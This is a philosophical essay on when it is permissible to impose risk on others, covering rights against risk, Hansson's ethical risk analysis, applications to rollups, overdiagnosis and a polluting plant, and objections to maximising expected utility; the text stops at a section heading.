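# When It Is Permissible to Impose Risk on Others: Rights, Exemptions and Hypothetical Retrospection

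## What imposing a risk means and why it needs a rule of its own

The ethics of risk is the part of moral philosophy concerned with actions that might or might not harm someone. Its main question is when one person may expose another to possible harm. Almost everyone does this daily. Drivers endanger pedestrians, people who burn coal at home slightly increase their neighbours' health risks, and anyone cooking in a flat could set fire to the building. Philosophers came to the subject late because most moral theories start from cases in which the person acting knows the outcome of each option.

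In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007), Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, compares two people who each throw a brick off a high building. One throws it down on a person, and the other throws it without checking whether anyone is below. Both acts are wrong, but in different ways, and Hansson doubts that a probability calculus can express the difference.

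An aimed brick is usually more likely to hit someone than a carelessly thrown one, but the two throws differ morally even when the odds are equal. Suppose one person aims a brick at someone but is such a poor shot that the chance of killing them is one in a hundred. Another throws a brick into an alley without bothering to look, and the chance that it kills a passer-by is also one in a hundred. The probability and the possible harm are the same, but only the first person tried to kill somebody.

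David McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, discusses two cases with the same risk and the same benefit. A man goes for a drive every Sunday, purely for pleasure, which imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on Jones, who lives by the road. He could get the same pleasure from playing Russian roulette on Jones with one bullet in a million chambers. The drive is clearly permissible, but many people would find the roulette impermissible. McCarthy suggests that they are responding to the man's intentions, since he intends the risk to Jones when he plays roulette but only foresees it when he drives.

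Intention can't be the whole explanation, though. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, imagines a man whose toaster is broken and who agrees to play very-low-risk roulette on his neighbour in return for toast. The man has no wish to endanger anybody, but Smith thinks his conduct is hardly better than if he had wanted the danger for its own sake, and that seems right. The careless brick-thrower also acts wrongly without intending harm. So the missing factor is wider than intention, and it probably has several parts. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists agency, intention and consent among them, and adds that it matters whether a person who hopes to make a fortune risks his own life for it or somebody else's.

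### Risk, expected harm and uncertainty

Some of the trouble comes from the word *risk*, because people switch between its meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes five. A risk can be an unwanted event that may or may not occur, as when a doctor lists lung cancer among the risks of smoking. It can be the cause of such an event, as in "smoking is a health risk". It can be the probability of the event: the risk that a smoking-related disease will shorten a smoker's life is about 50%. In professional risk analysis, it usually means the probability of the event multiplied by a measure of its severity. This usage entered the field with an American study of reactor safety in 1975, and some analysts regard it as the only correct one. Finally, decision theorists speak of a decision "under risk" when the decision-maker knows the relevant probabilities.

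A clearer name for the risk analysts' quantity is *expected harm*. To calculate it, multiply the size of each possible harm by its probability and add up the results:

$$\text{expected harm} = p_1h_1 + p_2h_2 + \dots + p_nh_n$$

McCarthy gives the standard illustration, in which a 10% chance of a harm of ten units, a 1% chance of a harm of a hundred units and a certain harm of one unit all have an expected harm of one unit. Expected harm makes very different dangers comparable by discarding everything about them except size and probability. On the numbers above, the two bricks have the same expected harm.

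Most philosophers who write about risk use the word in its looser everyday sense, for any situation in which something bad might happen. A *risk imposition* is an act by one person or group that exposes another to possible harm.

*Uncertainty* also has an everyday and a technical meaning. In ordinary speech, uncertainty is a state of mind, while risk has more to do with the world. Someone who doesn't know whether grass snakes are poisonous is uncertain, but runs no risk of poisoning, because grass snakes aren't poisonous. In decision theory, a person decides under uncertainty when the probabilities are unavailable or only partly available ("somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4"). Taken strictly, this makes nearly every real decision a decision under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that probabilities are fully known in textbook cases about dice and coins, but that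 anyone who treats a practical problem this way has chosen to simplify it. The simplification is harmless for a machine part with a long service record, but much less so for a new type of part whose failure rate is an expert's estimate.

Doubts about a risk estimate matter morally because the people who bear a risk are often not the people who estimated it. Hansson observes that for a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the danger. He also describes checking a revolver carefully and concluding that it is empty. He would then say he *knows* it is unloaded, but if somebody pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he could reasonably say no. How much doubt a person may ignore depends on what is at stake and, one might add, on who would be harmed. By the time a probability is reported as a single number, somebody has already decided which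 doubts to leave out.

### Pure risk impositions, and infringing a right

When a risk turns into an injury, it is hard to tell how much of the wrong lies in the injury and how much in the risking. Philosophers therefore study the *pure risk imposition*, in which the harm never occurs and the exposed person suffers no other ill effect. In Smith's example, A loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at B's head and pulls the trigger, but the gun doesn't fire because the chamber under the hammer is empty. B is asleep and never feels any fear. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the legal philosopher John Oberdiek insists on the same restriction, because if risking is wrong in itself, the explanation can't rely on injuries or emotional distress.

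A has plainly done something wrong, and Smith argues that he has done more than break a general moral rule. No amount of pleasure, for A or for an audience, could justify the act. B or a bystander could have used force to stop it, and the state could fairly punish A for it. These are the usual signs that an act violates someone's rights. But A doesn't seem to have violated B's right not to be harmed, since nothing happened to B. The obvious alternative is a separate right not to be exposed to the risk.

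Some philosophers resist that step because they hold that even a pure risk imposition harms its victim, by frustrating her interests or narrowing her choices, so the ordinary right against harm is enough. Smith replies that this would rename the problem without solving it. That seems right, because if exposure to risk counts as harm, a driver harms everyone along the road, and we still have to say which of those harms are permissible.

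To *infringe* a right is to act against it, and to *violate* a right, in the terminology Smith describes, is to infringe it without sufficient justification. In McCarthy's version of the standard example, you are away on holiday and I suddenly need a small amount of a drug that you own and have plenty of to survive. I may take it, but I owe you compensation afterwards. I would owe you nothing if the drug had not been yours, so the debt is evidence that you still had your right when I took the drug, and that I infringed the right without violating it.

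One could deny this and say that you only ever had a right that I not take the drug *impermissibly*. McCarthy rejects this because one would then have to know what is permissible before knowing what the right forbids, which makes the right useless as an explanation. The distinction matters for risk because it lets someone hold that drivers infringe a right of the people they endanger without concluding that nobody may drive. Whether ordinary driving does infringe anyone's right is disputed. Smith worries that rights count for little if a wish for toast can justify infringing them.

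### Why decision theory cannot supply the missing rule

A division of labour between moral philosophers and decision theorists offers a respectable explanation for why moral philosophers neglected risk. Moral philosophers work out the value of definite outcomes. Decision theorists take those values as given, add the probabilities, and derive what it is rational to do. If moral reflection has settled that outcome X is worth 10 and Y is worth 0, then on the usual method a 50% chance of each is worth 5, and no further moral judgement is needed. Thought experiments in moral philosophy fit this arrangement well. In the trolley problem, where a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one, the reader knows exactly who dies under each option.

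Eva Erman and Niklas Möller (2018), in *The Interdependence of Risk and Moral Theory*, call this the division-of-labour premise and remark that writers on both sides often leave it implicit. Hansson thinks it "grossly misleading". He attacks its underlying assumption that the values of outcomes that are certain, together with their probabilities, completely fix the value of a probabilistic mixture of them. If that assumption fails, every moral theory needs a way to get from its verdicts on outcomes that are certain to a verdict on a mixture of them. One can call this the *mixture appraisal problem*, though in 2004 Hansson called it the causal dilution problem.

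Hansson has two arguments against the assumption. The first is that people have moral intuitions about risky acts as well as about definite outcomes, and he finds no good reason to think their intuitions about outcomes are always more reliable. In many areas of life, people have more experience of uncertain prospects than of certain ones. It would be odd to discard all their judgements about risky acts and calculate new ones from their judgements about certain outcomes. He proposes adjusting the two sets of judgements to each other until they conflict less, though he doubts that this process is ever finished.

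The more important argument is that taking or imposing a risk has moral features that belong to none of its possible outcomes. Risks, Hansson writes, "do not just 'exist'; they are taken, run, or imposed." In the earlier example of the careless brick, the possible outcomes are a dead passer-by and a broken brick on an empty pavement, and neither includes the carelessness. The broken brick is morally trivial, and it is also what results when a careful worker looks down, sees nobody and lets the brick fall.

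A defender of the division of labour can reply by describing the outcomes more fully. One outcome could be "a broken brick on the pavement, carelessly thrown", with a negative value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that outcomes defined widely enough can include intentions and infringed rights, but denies that this covers the moral significance of the risk-taking as such. The denial is brief, and a determined opponent might not accept it. Even then, the fuller description doesn't save the division of labour. Decision theory was supposed to spare us from having to judge how bad it is to expose a person to that danger, for that reason, without asking her, but we have to make that judgement before we can put a value on "carelessly thrown".

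It is less clear how far this damages any particular theory, and Erman and Möller are cautious about it. Expected harm may work well for comparing two safety designs when the same people bear the risk on the same terms under both. Classical hedonistic utilitarianism judges an act by the happiness it actually produces, so it has no theoretical need for a concept of risk. If the brick hits nobody, it did no harm, however careless the act was. Erman and Möller also leave open whether a moral theory has to guide action. But anyone who must approve or forbid a risk has to decide before the outcome is known, and will want a theory that can guide that decision.

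### How the debate began

The modern discussion goes back to Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he asked how small a probability of a rights-violating harm is enough to violate the right. He found no satisfactory answer within a theory of natural rights. Most writers on the question in the 1980s were also pessimistic. Peter Railton suspected that rights theories descended from John Locke could not give an adequate account of risk, and Dennis McKerlie argued in 1986 that no adequate theory of rights could explain the relevant facts. Judith Thomson, in work leading up to *The Realm of Rights* (1990), gave several arguments against a general right not to be put at risk. McCarthy opposed this pessimism in his 1997 article. He defended the right but held that infringing it is often permissible.

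Hansson came to a related position from the study of technological risk. In a 2003 paper, and again in the 2004 article, he started from a *defeasible* right against exposure to risk, meaning one that a sufficient justification can override, and asked what could count as such a justification. In doing so, he gave up looking for a formula that turns verdicts on outcomes that are certain into verdicts on risky ones. His book *The Ethics of Risk* (Hansson 2013) covers the subject at length. The matter is not settled, and in 2024 Smith still described the puzzles about such a right as notorious.

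### What a judge of a risk has to ask

Someone who has to decide whether a particular risk imposition is permissible needs more than a probability and a number of deaths. Taking Hansson's approach as the main route and his rivals' proposals as checks on it, the questions come in this order:

1. Who bears the risk, what could happen to them, who benefits, and who makes the decision?
2. Does the act infringe the right of those people not to be exposed to risk, or have they genuinely agreed to it?
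3. Does the exposure belong to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of each person who bears it?
4. If the person imposing the risk pleads that it is tiny, that nobody could detect its effects or that the public already accepts it, does the plea stand up?
5. Could compensation, or reasons that each affected person could accept, justify the act where a fair exchange of risks and benefits does not?
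6. Would the decision look defensible later, in each of the ways events might turn out, judged by what the decision-maker knew at the time? Hansson's name for this exercise is hypothetical retrospection.
7. If the act is permissible, what does the person who imposes the risk still owe to those who bear it?

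## Setting out a case: who is exposed, who benefits and who decides

An estimate of expected harm does not show who is exposed to the risk, who benefits from it or who decides on it. Hansson and Hermansson's *three-party model*, proposed in 2007, records these three roles, which occur in almost every decision about risk.

One person can hold several roles. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, applies the model to self-driving cars and notes that a passenger runs some risk and benefits from the ride. A pedestrian runs a risk from the same car without getting a ride, and neither of them decides how the car is programmed.

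By pairing the roles, Hermansson and Hansson arrived at seven questions. Goodall quotes the list from a chapter that Hansson published in the same year. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. How far do the people exposed to the risk benefit from it?
2. Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair?
3. Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair?
4. How far do the people who run the risk decide about it themselves?
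5. Can they get all the relevant information?
6. Are there exposed people whom nobody can inform or include in the decision?
7. Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure?

Questions 1 to 3 compare exposed people with beneficiaries, questions 4 to 6 compare exposed people with decision-makers, and question 7 concerns decision-makers who are also beneficiaries.

Hermansson and Hansson illustrated the questions with examples from the railway sector, and a hypothetical line shows why a railway suits them. It carries commuters and tanks of chlorine through the same town. The commuters get a journey in return for their risk. A family that lives beside the track and never takes the train gets much less, and may not know what is in the tanks. Nobody can consult the people who will move into the street in ten years. If the railway company saves money by sending the chlorine through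 the town instead of around it, the answer to question 7 is yes. Rerouting the tanks would help the family, but it would also move some of the danger to people along the other line, so question 2 would arise again there.

Goodall gives an example of a safety measure that makes question 2 pressing. A patent describes a self-driving car in the middle lane of a motorway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. The self-driving car keeps closer to the small car, presumably because a collision with it would be less severe. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than the drivers of small cars. The total harm goes down, but some of the risk moves from truck drivers to the drivers of small cars, and nobody in either group agreed to it. Goodall thinks this may be legal but seems unfair, though he thinks the public might accept it if the manufacturer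 explained openly how the software divides the risk.

### The three steps of an ethical risk analysis

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, based a three-step procedure on the same roles. He intends it to supplement the ordinary calculation of probabilities and severities.

The first step is to identify the people concerned and assign them to the roles. Decision-makers can be hard to find. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) applies the procedure to rollups, services that process transactions in bulk outside the Ethereum blockchain and then post a compressed record back to it. The companies that operate rollups make decisions about users' money. The paper also counts the firms that sell them ready-made rollup systems as decision-makers, because a default setting can determine whether users can withdraw their money in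 an emergency. It seems right to treat anyone whose choices change the risk as a decision-maker.

The second step is to look at how the roles combine. Everyone involved in the case holds at least one of the three roles, so there are seven possible combinations. Ishmaev and colleagues treat two of them as the main warning signs.

In one case, a person decides and benefits but bears little or none of the risk. This person has an incentive to take more risk than the people who bear it would choose, and is hard to hold to account because those people have no control over the decision. In the other case, a person bears the risk but neither benefits nor decides. She has no reason of her own to accept the risk and no way to refuse it. The two cases often occur together, since a decision-maker who has escaped the risk has usually left it with somebody else.

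People who only benefit may have done nothing wrong, but they gain from risks that others bear, which raises a question of justice. People who bear the risk and benefit from it but have no say may come out well ahead, yet somebody else has made the trade for them. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), who use the same roles to classify the people involved with AI systems, draw on republican political theory to explain why this is troubling. People who cannot influence a decision depend on those who can, which leaves them open to domination. They argue that decision-makers who meet their ethical responsibilities keep this dependence from becoming domination. However, this gives dependent people little protection if they cannot hold decision-makers to those responsibilities.

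None of these combinations proves that a risk is impermissible. A surgeon decides how to operate and earns a fee while the patient bears the danger, but surgery is acceptable because the patient has the most to gain and can refuse. The labels can also make a risk look more acceptable than it is if one ignores how much each person could gain or lose. Ishmaev and colleagues mention a user who moves funds onto a rollup to make one cheaper transaction. She counts as a beneficiary, but if she could lose far more than she saves, her position is close to that of someone who only bears the risk.

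The third step is further deliberation, and Hansson names four parts of it:

- *Individual risk-benefit weighing* compares each person's risks with that same person's benefits.
- *Distributional analysis* compares the shares of different people.
- *Rights analysis* deals with whether the exposure infringes anyone's rights, and with what people have actually agreed to.
- *Power analysis* deals with who can change the risk and whether anybody can stop them.

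Hansson also leaves until this step the people in secondary roles, such as experts and journalists.

The rollup study shows how the last two parts can change a verdict. In 111 of the 129 projects that Ishmaev and colleagues examined, the operators could replace the underlying contracts immediately, without giving users time to withdraw their money first. A user who had accepted the old risks could therefore be exposed to new ones before she could leave. Most of the 32 incidents they collected from 2022 to 2025 were outages, and few reflected this danger. They still give it high priority because users who couldn't leave might lose so much. That judgement is reasonable, but someone who ranked the dangers by how often they had caused trouble would have put outages first.

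### An application: overdiagnosis

*Risk, Overdiagnosis and Ethical Justifications* (Rogers, Entwistle and Carter, 2019) is one of the few detailed attempts to apply Hansson's ideas to real practices. It uses the criteria from his 2013 book instead of the three-step procedure, but both concern what the exposed people gain, what they accept and how much say they have.

Overdiagnosis happens when a diagnosis does a person more harm than good, often because the condition would never have developed into serious disease. It is usually impossible to tell which patients have been overdiagnosed. Estimates of its probability in breast cancer screening range from 10% to 50%, which Rogers and colleagues compare to Russian roulette with one, two or three bullets in the gun. They chose preventive medicine as their case because health services offer it to healthy people who haven't come in with a complaint,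 so it looks more like imposing a risk than ordinary treatment does.

They turned Hansson's criteria into four questions and put them to three practices: an idealised public breast screening programme, a company that sells personal genome tests, and a clinical guideline that lowers the blood pressure at which doctors diagnose hypertension. The answers of Rogers and colleagues were:

| Question | Breast screening | Genome testing | Hypertension guideline |
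|---|---|---|---|
| Is it part of a social practice that persistently seeks justice? | Yes, in principle | No | No, on balance |
| Does the practice work to each individual's advantage? | Equivocal | Equivocal | No, on balance |
| Do individuals in fact accept the exposure? | No | Equivocal | No |
| Do they have as much influence over it as everyone in their position could have without losing the benefits? | No | No | No |

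None of the practices meets all four conditions, and Rogers and colleagues conclude that at least some preventive practices that risk overdiagnosis are unjustified. The case against the hypertension guideline is the strongest. About 80% of the people it newly labels as having hypertension get the harms of the label without any additional reduction in cardiovascular disease, and only about 9% benefit on balance.

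The other answers in the table are less secure. In Hansson's wording, a person accepts a practice by making use of its advantages, and many women do attend breast screening. Rogers and colleagues answer "no" on acceptance because many of these women don't know that screening carries a risk of overdiagnosis. Requiring them to know this is stricter than Hansson's wording, though arguably better.

The "no" answers in the row on influence are harder to interpret. Rogers and colleagues admit that they can't see how any practice could meet this condition. Even drivers have few formal opportunities to influence traffic rules, and driving is Hansson's own example of an acceptable practice. Treating influence as equal because nobody has any would defeat the purpose of the condition. If driving also fails it, a "no" in this row is weak evidence against screening.

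Rogers and colleagues also found that the answers depend on how broadly the practice is defined. Universal healthcare is probably to everyone's advantage, but a particular screening programme may not be. Hansson doesn't say whether a practice must meet every condition, or whether it can meet one partly. Rogers and colleagues suggest that the criteria may be most useful for identifying more of the morally relevant facts. Their results support that modest claim better than they support a firm verdict on screening.

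### The plant case

The following example is constructed, with figures chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A polluting plant adds 1 in 20,000 to the yearly risk of death of each of its 2,000 neighbours, so the expected number of deaths is

$$2{,}000 \times \frac{1}{20{,}000} = 0.1 \text{ a year.}$$

On average, then, the plant kills one neighbour every ten years. If the deaths are independent of one another, nobody dies in about nine years out of ten. The plant gives each of 1,000,000 citizens, including the neighbours, a benefit worth €20 a year. A filter would cut the risk tenfold, to 1 in 200,000 a year for each neighbour and 0.01 expected deaths a year. It would cost €3 million a year, or €3 per citizen if they all shared the cost equally.

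The example values a death at €5 million. Such figures are the amount a society will spend to prevent one expected death among many people who each run a small risk. Goodall, who cites an official American value of $9.4 million, warns that paying that sum does not make it legal to kill someone.

Suppose that the plant's managers decide whether to install the filter, that a public authority decides whether the plant may operate, and that all these people live outside the affected neighbourhood. Nobody has asked the neighbours for their agreement. The roles are then as follows:

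| Group | Exposed to the risk? | Benefits? | Decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2,000 neighbours | Yes, 1 in 20,000 a year | Yes, €20 a year | No |
| Managers and officials | No | Yes, €20 a year | Yes |
| All other citizens, about 998,000 | No | Yes, €20 a year | No |

The managers and officials decide and benefit without bearing the risk, which is one of the two main warning signs. An official personally gains only €20, which is hardly a corrupting incentive. The managers could gain much more if the company would have to pay for the filter and their salaries depended on its profits. The other citizens only benefit. Most of them have probably never thought about the plant, but their €20 comes from an activity that endangers somebody else.

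The neighbours are close to the position of people who only bear the risk, even though they also benefit, which nominally puts them in one of the milder combinations. If a death is valued at €5 million, a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000 amounts to an expected harm of €250 a year for each neighbour, against a benefit of €20. Each neighbour is therefore €230 a year worse off in expectation, although the total benefit is far larger than the total expected harm. The filter reduces each neighbour's expected harm to €25 a year, which is still slightly more than the benefit, and the gap is larger if the neighbours help to pay for the filter.

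## Why weighing total harms against total benefits does not settle the matter

The plant leaves each neighbour about €230 a year worse off in expectation, but it easily passes an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Each of 1,000,000 citizens gains €20, and the expected harm is 0.1 deaths a year at €5 million each:

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 20 = 20 \text{ million euros of benefit}, \qquad 0.1 \times 5 \text{ million} = 0.5 \text{ million euros of harm.}$$

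The benefit is forty times the harm. The filter fails the same test because it would cost €3 million a year and prevent 0.09 expected deaths, worth €450,000. Installing it would reduce the plant's net benefit from €19.5 million to €16.95 million a year, so the analyst would advise running the plant without it.

Hansson objects to this kind of result. In his example, the Swedish population gains more from a polluting factory than it loses in health, but people living nearby bear the whole health risk and get a much smaller share of the gains. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, describes two ways to weigh risks against benefits. On the collectivist principle, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if and only if the benefit outweighs it, whoever gets that benefit. On the individualist principle, only the exposed person's own benefit counts. The plant passes the collectivist test by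 €19.5 million and fails the individualist one by €230 per neighbour. Neither principle is satisfactory when taken to extremes, since the collectivist one can ignore individual rights and the individualist one allows a small minority to block social progress.

The analyst adds across possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability, and also across people, setting a stranger's €20 against a neighbour's risk of death. A good argument for adding across outcomes might give no reason to add across people.

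### The mixture appraisal problem

Weighting outcomes by their probabilities is one answer to the mixture appraisal problem, which Hansson states in two versions. Both start from a moral theory that already covers acts and outcomes whose morally relevant properties are fixed. Such a theory can classify them as forbidden, permitted, required or better than an alternative.

- *General version:* given those verdicts, what should the theory's verdicts be on acts and outcomes whose properties are not fixed beforehand?
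- *Probabilistic version:* given those verdicts, what should the theory's verdicts be on probabilistic mixtures of such acts and outcomes?

A neighbour's situation is a probabilistic mixture, with a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying this year and a 19,999 in 20,000 chance of surviving. If nobody knew how dangerous the emissions were, her situation would fall under the general version only, and an answer to the probabilistic version would be useless until somebody guessed the probability of death.

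Even when the probabilities are known, judgments about outcomes that are certain to happen do not fully determine how to judge risks. Two officials might agree that every death is equally bad and that fifty deaths are fifty times as bad as one, yet one might refuse a small chance of fifty deaths that the other would accept. On Hansson's view, neither need be mistaken.

Utilitarians seem well placed to solve the problem, because their verdicts on certain outcomes are already numbers. They have two obvious solutions.

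### Judging a decision by what happens

Under *actualism*, a risky act has the value of whichever outcome occurs. Hansson's example is an engineer who must decide whether to reinforce a bridge before a single heavy transport crosses it. Without reinforcement, there is a 50% chance that the bridge will collapse. She doesn't reinforce it, and the bridge holds. According to actualism, she made the right decision. Most people would say that she took a terrible risk and was lucky.

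Under actualism, the same decision in the plant case can be right in one year and wrong in another. Suppose the managers do without the filter. If the plant kills nobody that year, they have saved €3 million at no cost, so they were right. If it kills a neighbour whom the filter would have saved, they have lost €5 million to save €3 million, so they were wrong. They couldn't have known beforehand which would happen. Hansson therefore finds actualism unusually unhelpful, since people need ethics largely for guidance.

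An actualist can reply by separating a *criterion of rightness*, the standard for what makes an act right, from a *decision procedure*, the method people should use to decide. The best investment may be the one that ends up earning the most, but no investor can use that as a method for choosing. *Risk Ethics* similarly concedes that actualism might serve for judging acts afterwards, but holds that decisions about the future would need another theory. Separating the two answers the complaint about guidance. However, the actualist must then defend the decision procedure, which for most utilitarians is to maximize expected utility, and any fault in that procedure becomes the actualist's problem too.

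The separation can also be made with a criterion that takes account of what people knew. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, interprets decision theory as identifying which acts are permissible given a person's evidence, without assuming that she could always follow the rule herself. On this interpretation, the engineer acted wrongly however well things went, which is a better verdict than the actualist's. But the interpretation doesn't help if the rule permits the wrong acts. If sending a man to almost certain death is unfair to him, it is unfair whether the person who sends him has done the calculation or merely happens to act in line with it.

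### Weighting outcomes by their probability

*Expected utility* is calculated like expected harm, except that it also includes good outcomes and counts harms as negative. The rule is to choose the act with the highest total. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, utilitarians are not committed to this rule. They could, for example, choose the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad. An objection to the rule is therefore not necessarily an objection to utilitarianism, though a utilitarian who rejects the rule needs a replacement.

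Hansson's counterexamples are choices between two dangers:

| Choice | Fewer expected deaths | More expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Large accident | 1 in 100,000 that fifty people die: 50 × 0.00001 = 0.0005 | 1 in 1,000 that one person dies: 1 × 0.001 = 0.001 |
| Concentrated risk | One person at 0.9: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | A hundred people at 0.01 each: 100 × 0.01 = 1 |
| Gas leak | A repairman at 0.9: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 10,000 residents at 0.001 each: 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 |

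Anyone who counts all deaths equally and maximizes expected utility must choose the middle column every time. Hansson thinks a reasonable person could sometimes choose the right-hand column.

**The large accident.** A cautious person might want to avoid a disaster that kills fifty people even if doing so raises the expected number of deaths. Expected utility rules out this sort of caution. *Risk Ethics* notes that some people see this as a defect, while others see it as a useful protection against spending too much on spectacular dangers. This seems the weakest of the three counterexamples, because it is unclear why fifty deaths in one accident should be worse than fifty deaths in fifty accidents. Fairness also supports expected utility if the choice is between a 1 in 100,000 risk of killing all fifty and a 1 in 1,000 risk of killing one person whose identity we know in advance, because avoiding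 the large accident would expose her to a hundred times the risk that each of the fifty would otherwise face.

A consequentialist who wants to allow such caution can adopt a risk-weighted theory. Briggs (2015), reviewing Lara Buchak's 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, explains that Buchak rejects the orthodox assumption that an ideally rational person is neutral about risk. She offers her theory as a rival account of rationality, not as a description of how people actually choose. Theories of this type typically rank an option's outcomes from worst to best and allow a cautious person to give the bad ones more weight than their probabilities alone would.

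A cautious official who gives extra weight to both dangers changes the verdict only if she multiplies the rarer one, the large accident, by more than twice as much as the single death. If she doubles both, the figures become 0.001 for the large accident and 0.002 for the single death, and the order stays the same. If she multiplies the large accident by five and doubles the single death, the figures become 0.0025 and 0.002, and she can reasonably avoid the large accident.

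Risk-weighting answers Hansson's objection about disasters but strengthens his objection about fairness. If the repairman goes in, at most one person dies. If somebody releases the gas, about ten people die on average, and many more could. A person who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes therefore has even more reason to send the repairman in.

Exposing a hundred people to a 1% risk of death each, rather than one person to a 90% risk, raises the expected number of deaths only from 0.9 to 1, and nobody has to face almost certain death. If the hundred risks are independent, there is also a 37% chance that nobody dies, compared with 10% if one person takes the whole risk. It is hard to believe that morality forbids such a small increase in expected deaths when it spares someone almost certain death, and this seems to be Hansson's strongest case.

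Hansson describes a gas leak in the machine room of a chemical factory that only one repairman is competent to stop. He can finish the work, but there is a 0.9 probability that an explosion will then kill him. The alternative is to release the gas at once, which puts him in no particular danger but exposes 10,000 people nearby. Hansson claims only that a rational decision-maker *may* refuse to send the repairman, in order not to treat him unfairly or infringe his rights. The claim has to be modest because refusing to send him raises the expected number of deaths from 0.9 to 10.

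Most people would want to know whether the repairman is willing to go, even though the expected number of deaths is the same if someone forces him.

### Giving priority to the worse off

Some consequentialists give extra weight to benefits and harms that affect people who are badly off. Whether this answers Hansson's worry about fairness depends on when we compare people. If we compare them after the event, everyone who dies is about equally badly off, repairman or resident, so the residents' ten expected deaths still outweigh the repairman's 0.9.

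Before the event, the repairman has by far the worst prospects. A crude way to account for this is to square each person's risk before adding the risks up. The repairman's risk then counts as 0.9² = 0.81, and the residents' risks total 10,000 × 0.001² = 0.01, so the rule protects him. But it protects him far too much, because it would forbid sending him in unless there were more than 810,000 residents, with more than 810 expected deaths among them. A formula that gave less extra weight to high risks would avoid this, but somebody would have to choose it, presumably by asking how many residents' lives it is right to risk for his sake.

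The squared rule also does not help the plant's neighbours. Because it magnifies large risks to individuals, small ones, such as the neighbours' yearly risk of 1 in 20,000, count for comparatively little. The neighbours can complain even though none of them is likely to die, because they bear the risk and other people get most of the benefit.

Giving priority to the worse off could help the neighbours in a different way if they were poor. The filter would then be justified if a euro's worth of benefit to a neighbour counted for nearly seven times as much as a euro to anyone else. Rich neighbours would not have this protection, although nobody would have asked for their consent either. This approach therefore meets part of Hansson's fairness objection but does not address consent.

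### The argument from the long run

The best argument for expected utility is that it produces good results over many decisions. Hansson imagines a region that can expect 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, good and bad luck largely cancel out. If the deaths are roughly independent, each total will usually be within about 40 of its expected value, so chance is very unlikely to erase the gap of 100. A government that makes seat belts compulsory can therefore be confident of saving about 100 lives a year. Hansson accepts the argument for decisions like this one.

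Hansson sees no compelling reason to maximize expected utility in a single decision about a rare event, taken in isolation. Suppose we must choose between a 0.001 probability of killing fifty people and a 0.1 probability of killing one. The expected numbers of deaths are 0.05 and 0.1, so maximizing expected utility means choosing the risk to the fifty. But if we face the choice only once, good and bad luck can't average out over many cases. Most probably nobody will die whichever option we choose, and we can't know which would kill fewer people.

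A natural reply is that few decisions stand alone. Regulators could adopt one rule for all safety equipment in cars, and following it consistently should reduce the total damage even if some individual choices turn out badly. Hansson agrees, and adds that larger groups of decisions can offset larger disasters. In practice, though, people have to divide decisions into manageable groups, and how they do so can affect the result. A regulator may give the protection of workers against radiation a different priority when considering it with other radiation problems than when considering it with other workplace dangers.

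No series of sensible decisions can make up for a nuclear war or an ecological collapse that threatens human life. According to Hansson, the Pentagon tried to weigh such outcomes anyway. It secretly assigned utilities to an accidental nuclear strike and to a failure to respond to an attack, and used them in designing its command systems.

Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, gives a more careful version of the long-run argument. Suppose 1,000 people have a deadly disease. A risky response has a 50% chance of saving them all and otherwise saves nobody, while a safe response is certain to save 400. The risky response saves 500 on average, but many people would choose the safe one, and Zhao agrees that this seems permissible. Appealing to the long run doesn't immediately show that they are mistaken, because an official may never face the same choice again, and even after a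 hundred such choices there is a 2.8% chance that the risky response will have saved no more people than the safe one.

Zhao therefore considers long series of decisions that may differ from one another. In the simplest case, where the choices are alike, the expected advantage of always choosing the option with the higher expected value grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. Making a hundred times as many decisions multiplies the expected advantage by a hundred but the effect of luck by only ten. Over a long enough series, even fairly cautious people would prefer that the option with the higher expected value be chosen every time. Zhao argues that they should then choose it on each occasion, since a person who keeps making exceptions ends up with the series of choices she wanted to avoid.

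This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that ordinary caution refutes expected utility, but Zhao acknowledges that it depends on certain conditions. The risks must be independent, which rules out a hundred bets that all depend on one coin toss. No single decision can be so important that it far outweighs the others. The argument may also fail for someone who has only a few decisions left to make. A public authority that licenses hundreds of ordinary factories could probably meet these conditions, but a government that takes a chance on nuclear war could not.

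At the beginning of the paper, Zhao limits the discussion to choices in which no option breaks a moral constraint, including constraints on actively imposing a risk of harm. This is the paper's most important restriction for the ethics of risk imposition. Both responses to the disease are ways of rescuing people from a danger that already exists. The plant, however, creates the danger, so whether it breaks such a constraint is the point in dispute.

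Even if the long-run argument succeeded completely, it would justify adding only across outcomes, not across people. Suppose the plant runs for forty years and the number of neighbours stays the same. It will kill about four of them, and the total will be somewhat easier to predict than in a single year. But a neighbour who stays throughout will have faced a risk of about 1 in 500 of being killed, with €800 in benefits against €10,000 in expected harm. Her position gets worse each year the plant runs, because the same people bear the risk every time. The long run would help her only if she also gained enough from risks that other people bear.

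### Putting fairness into the outcomes

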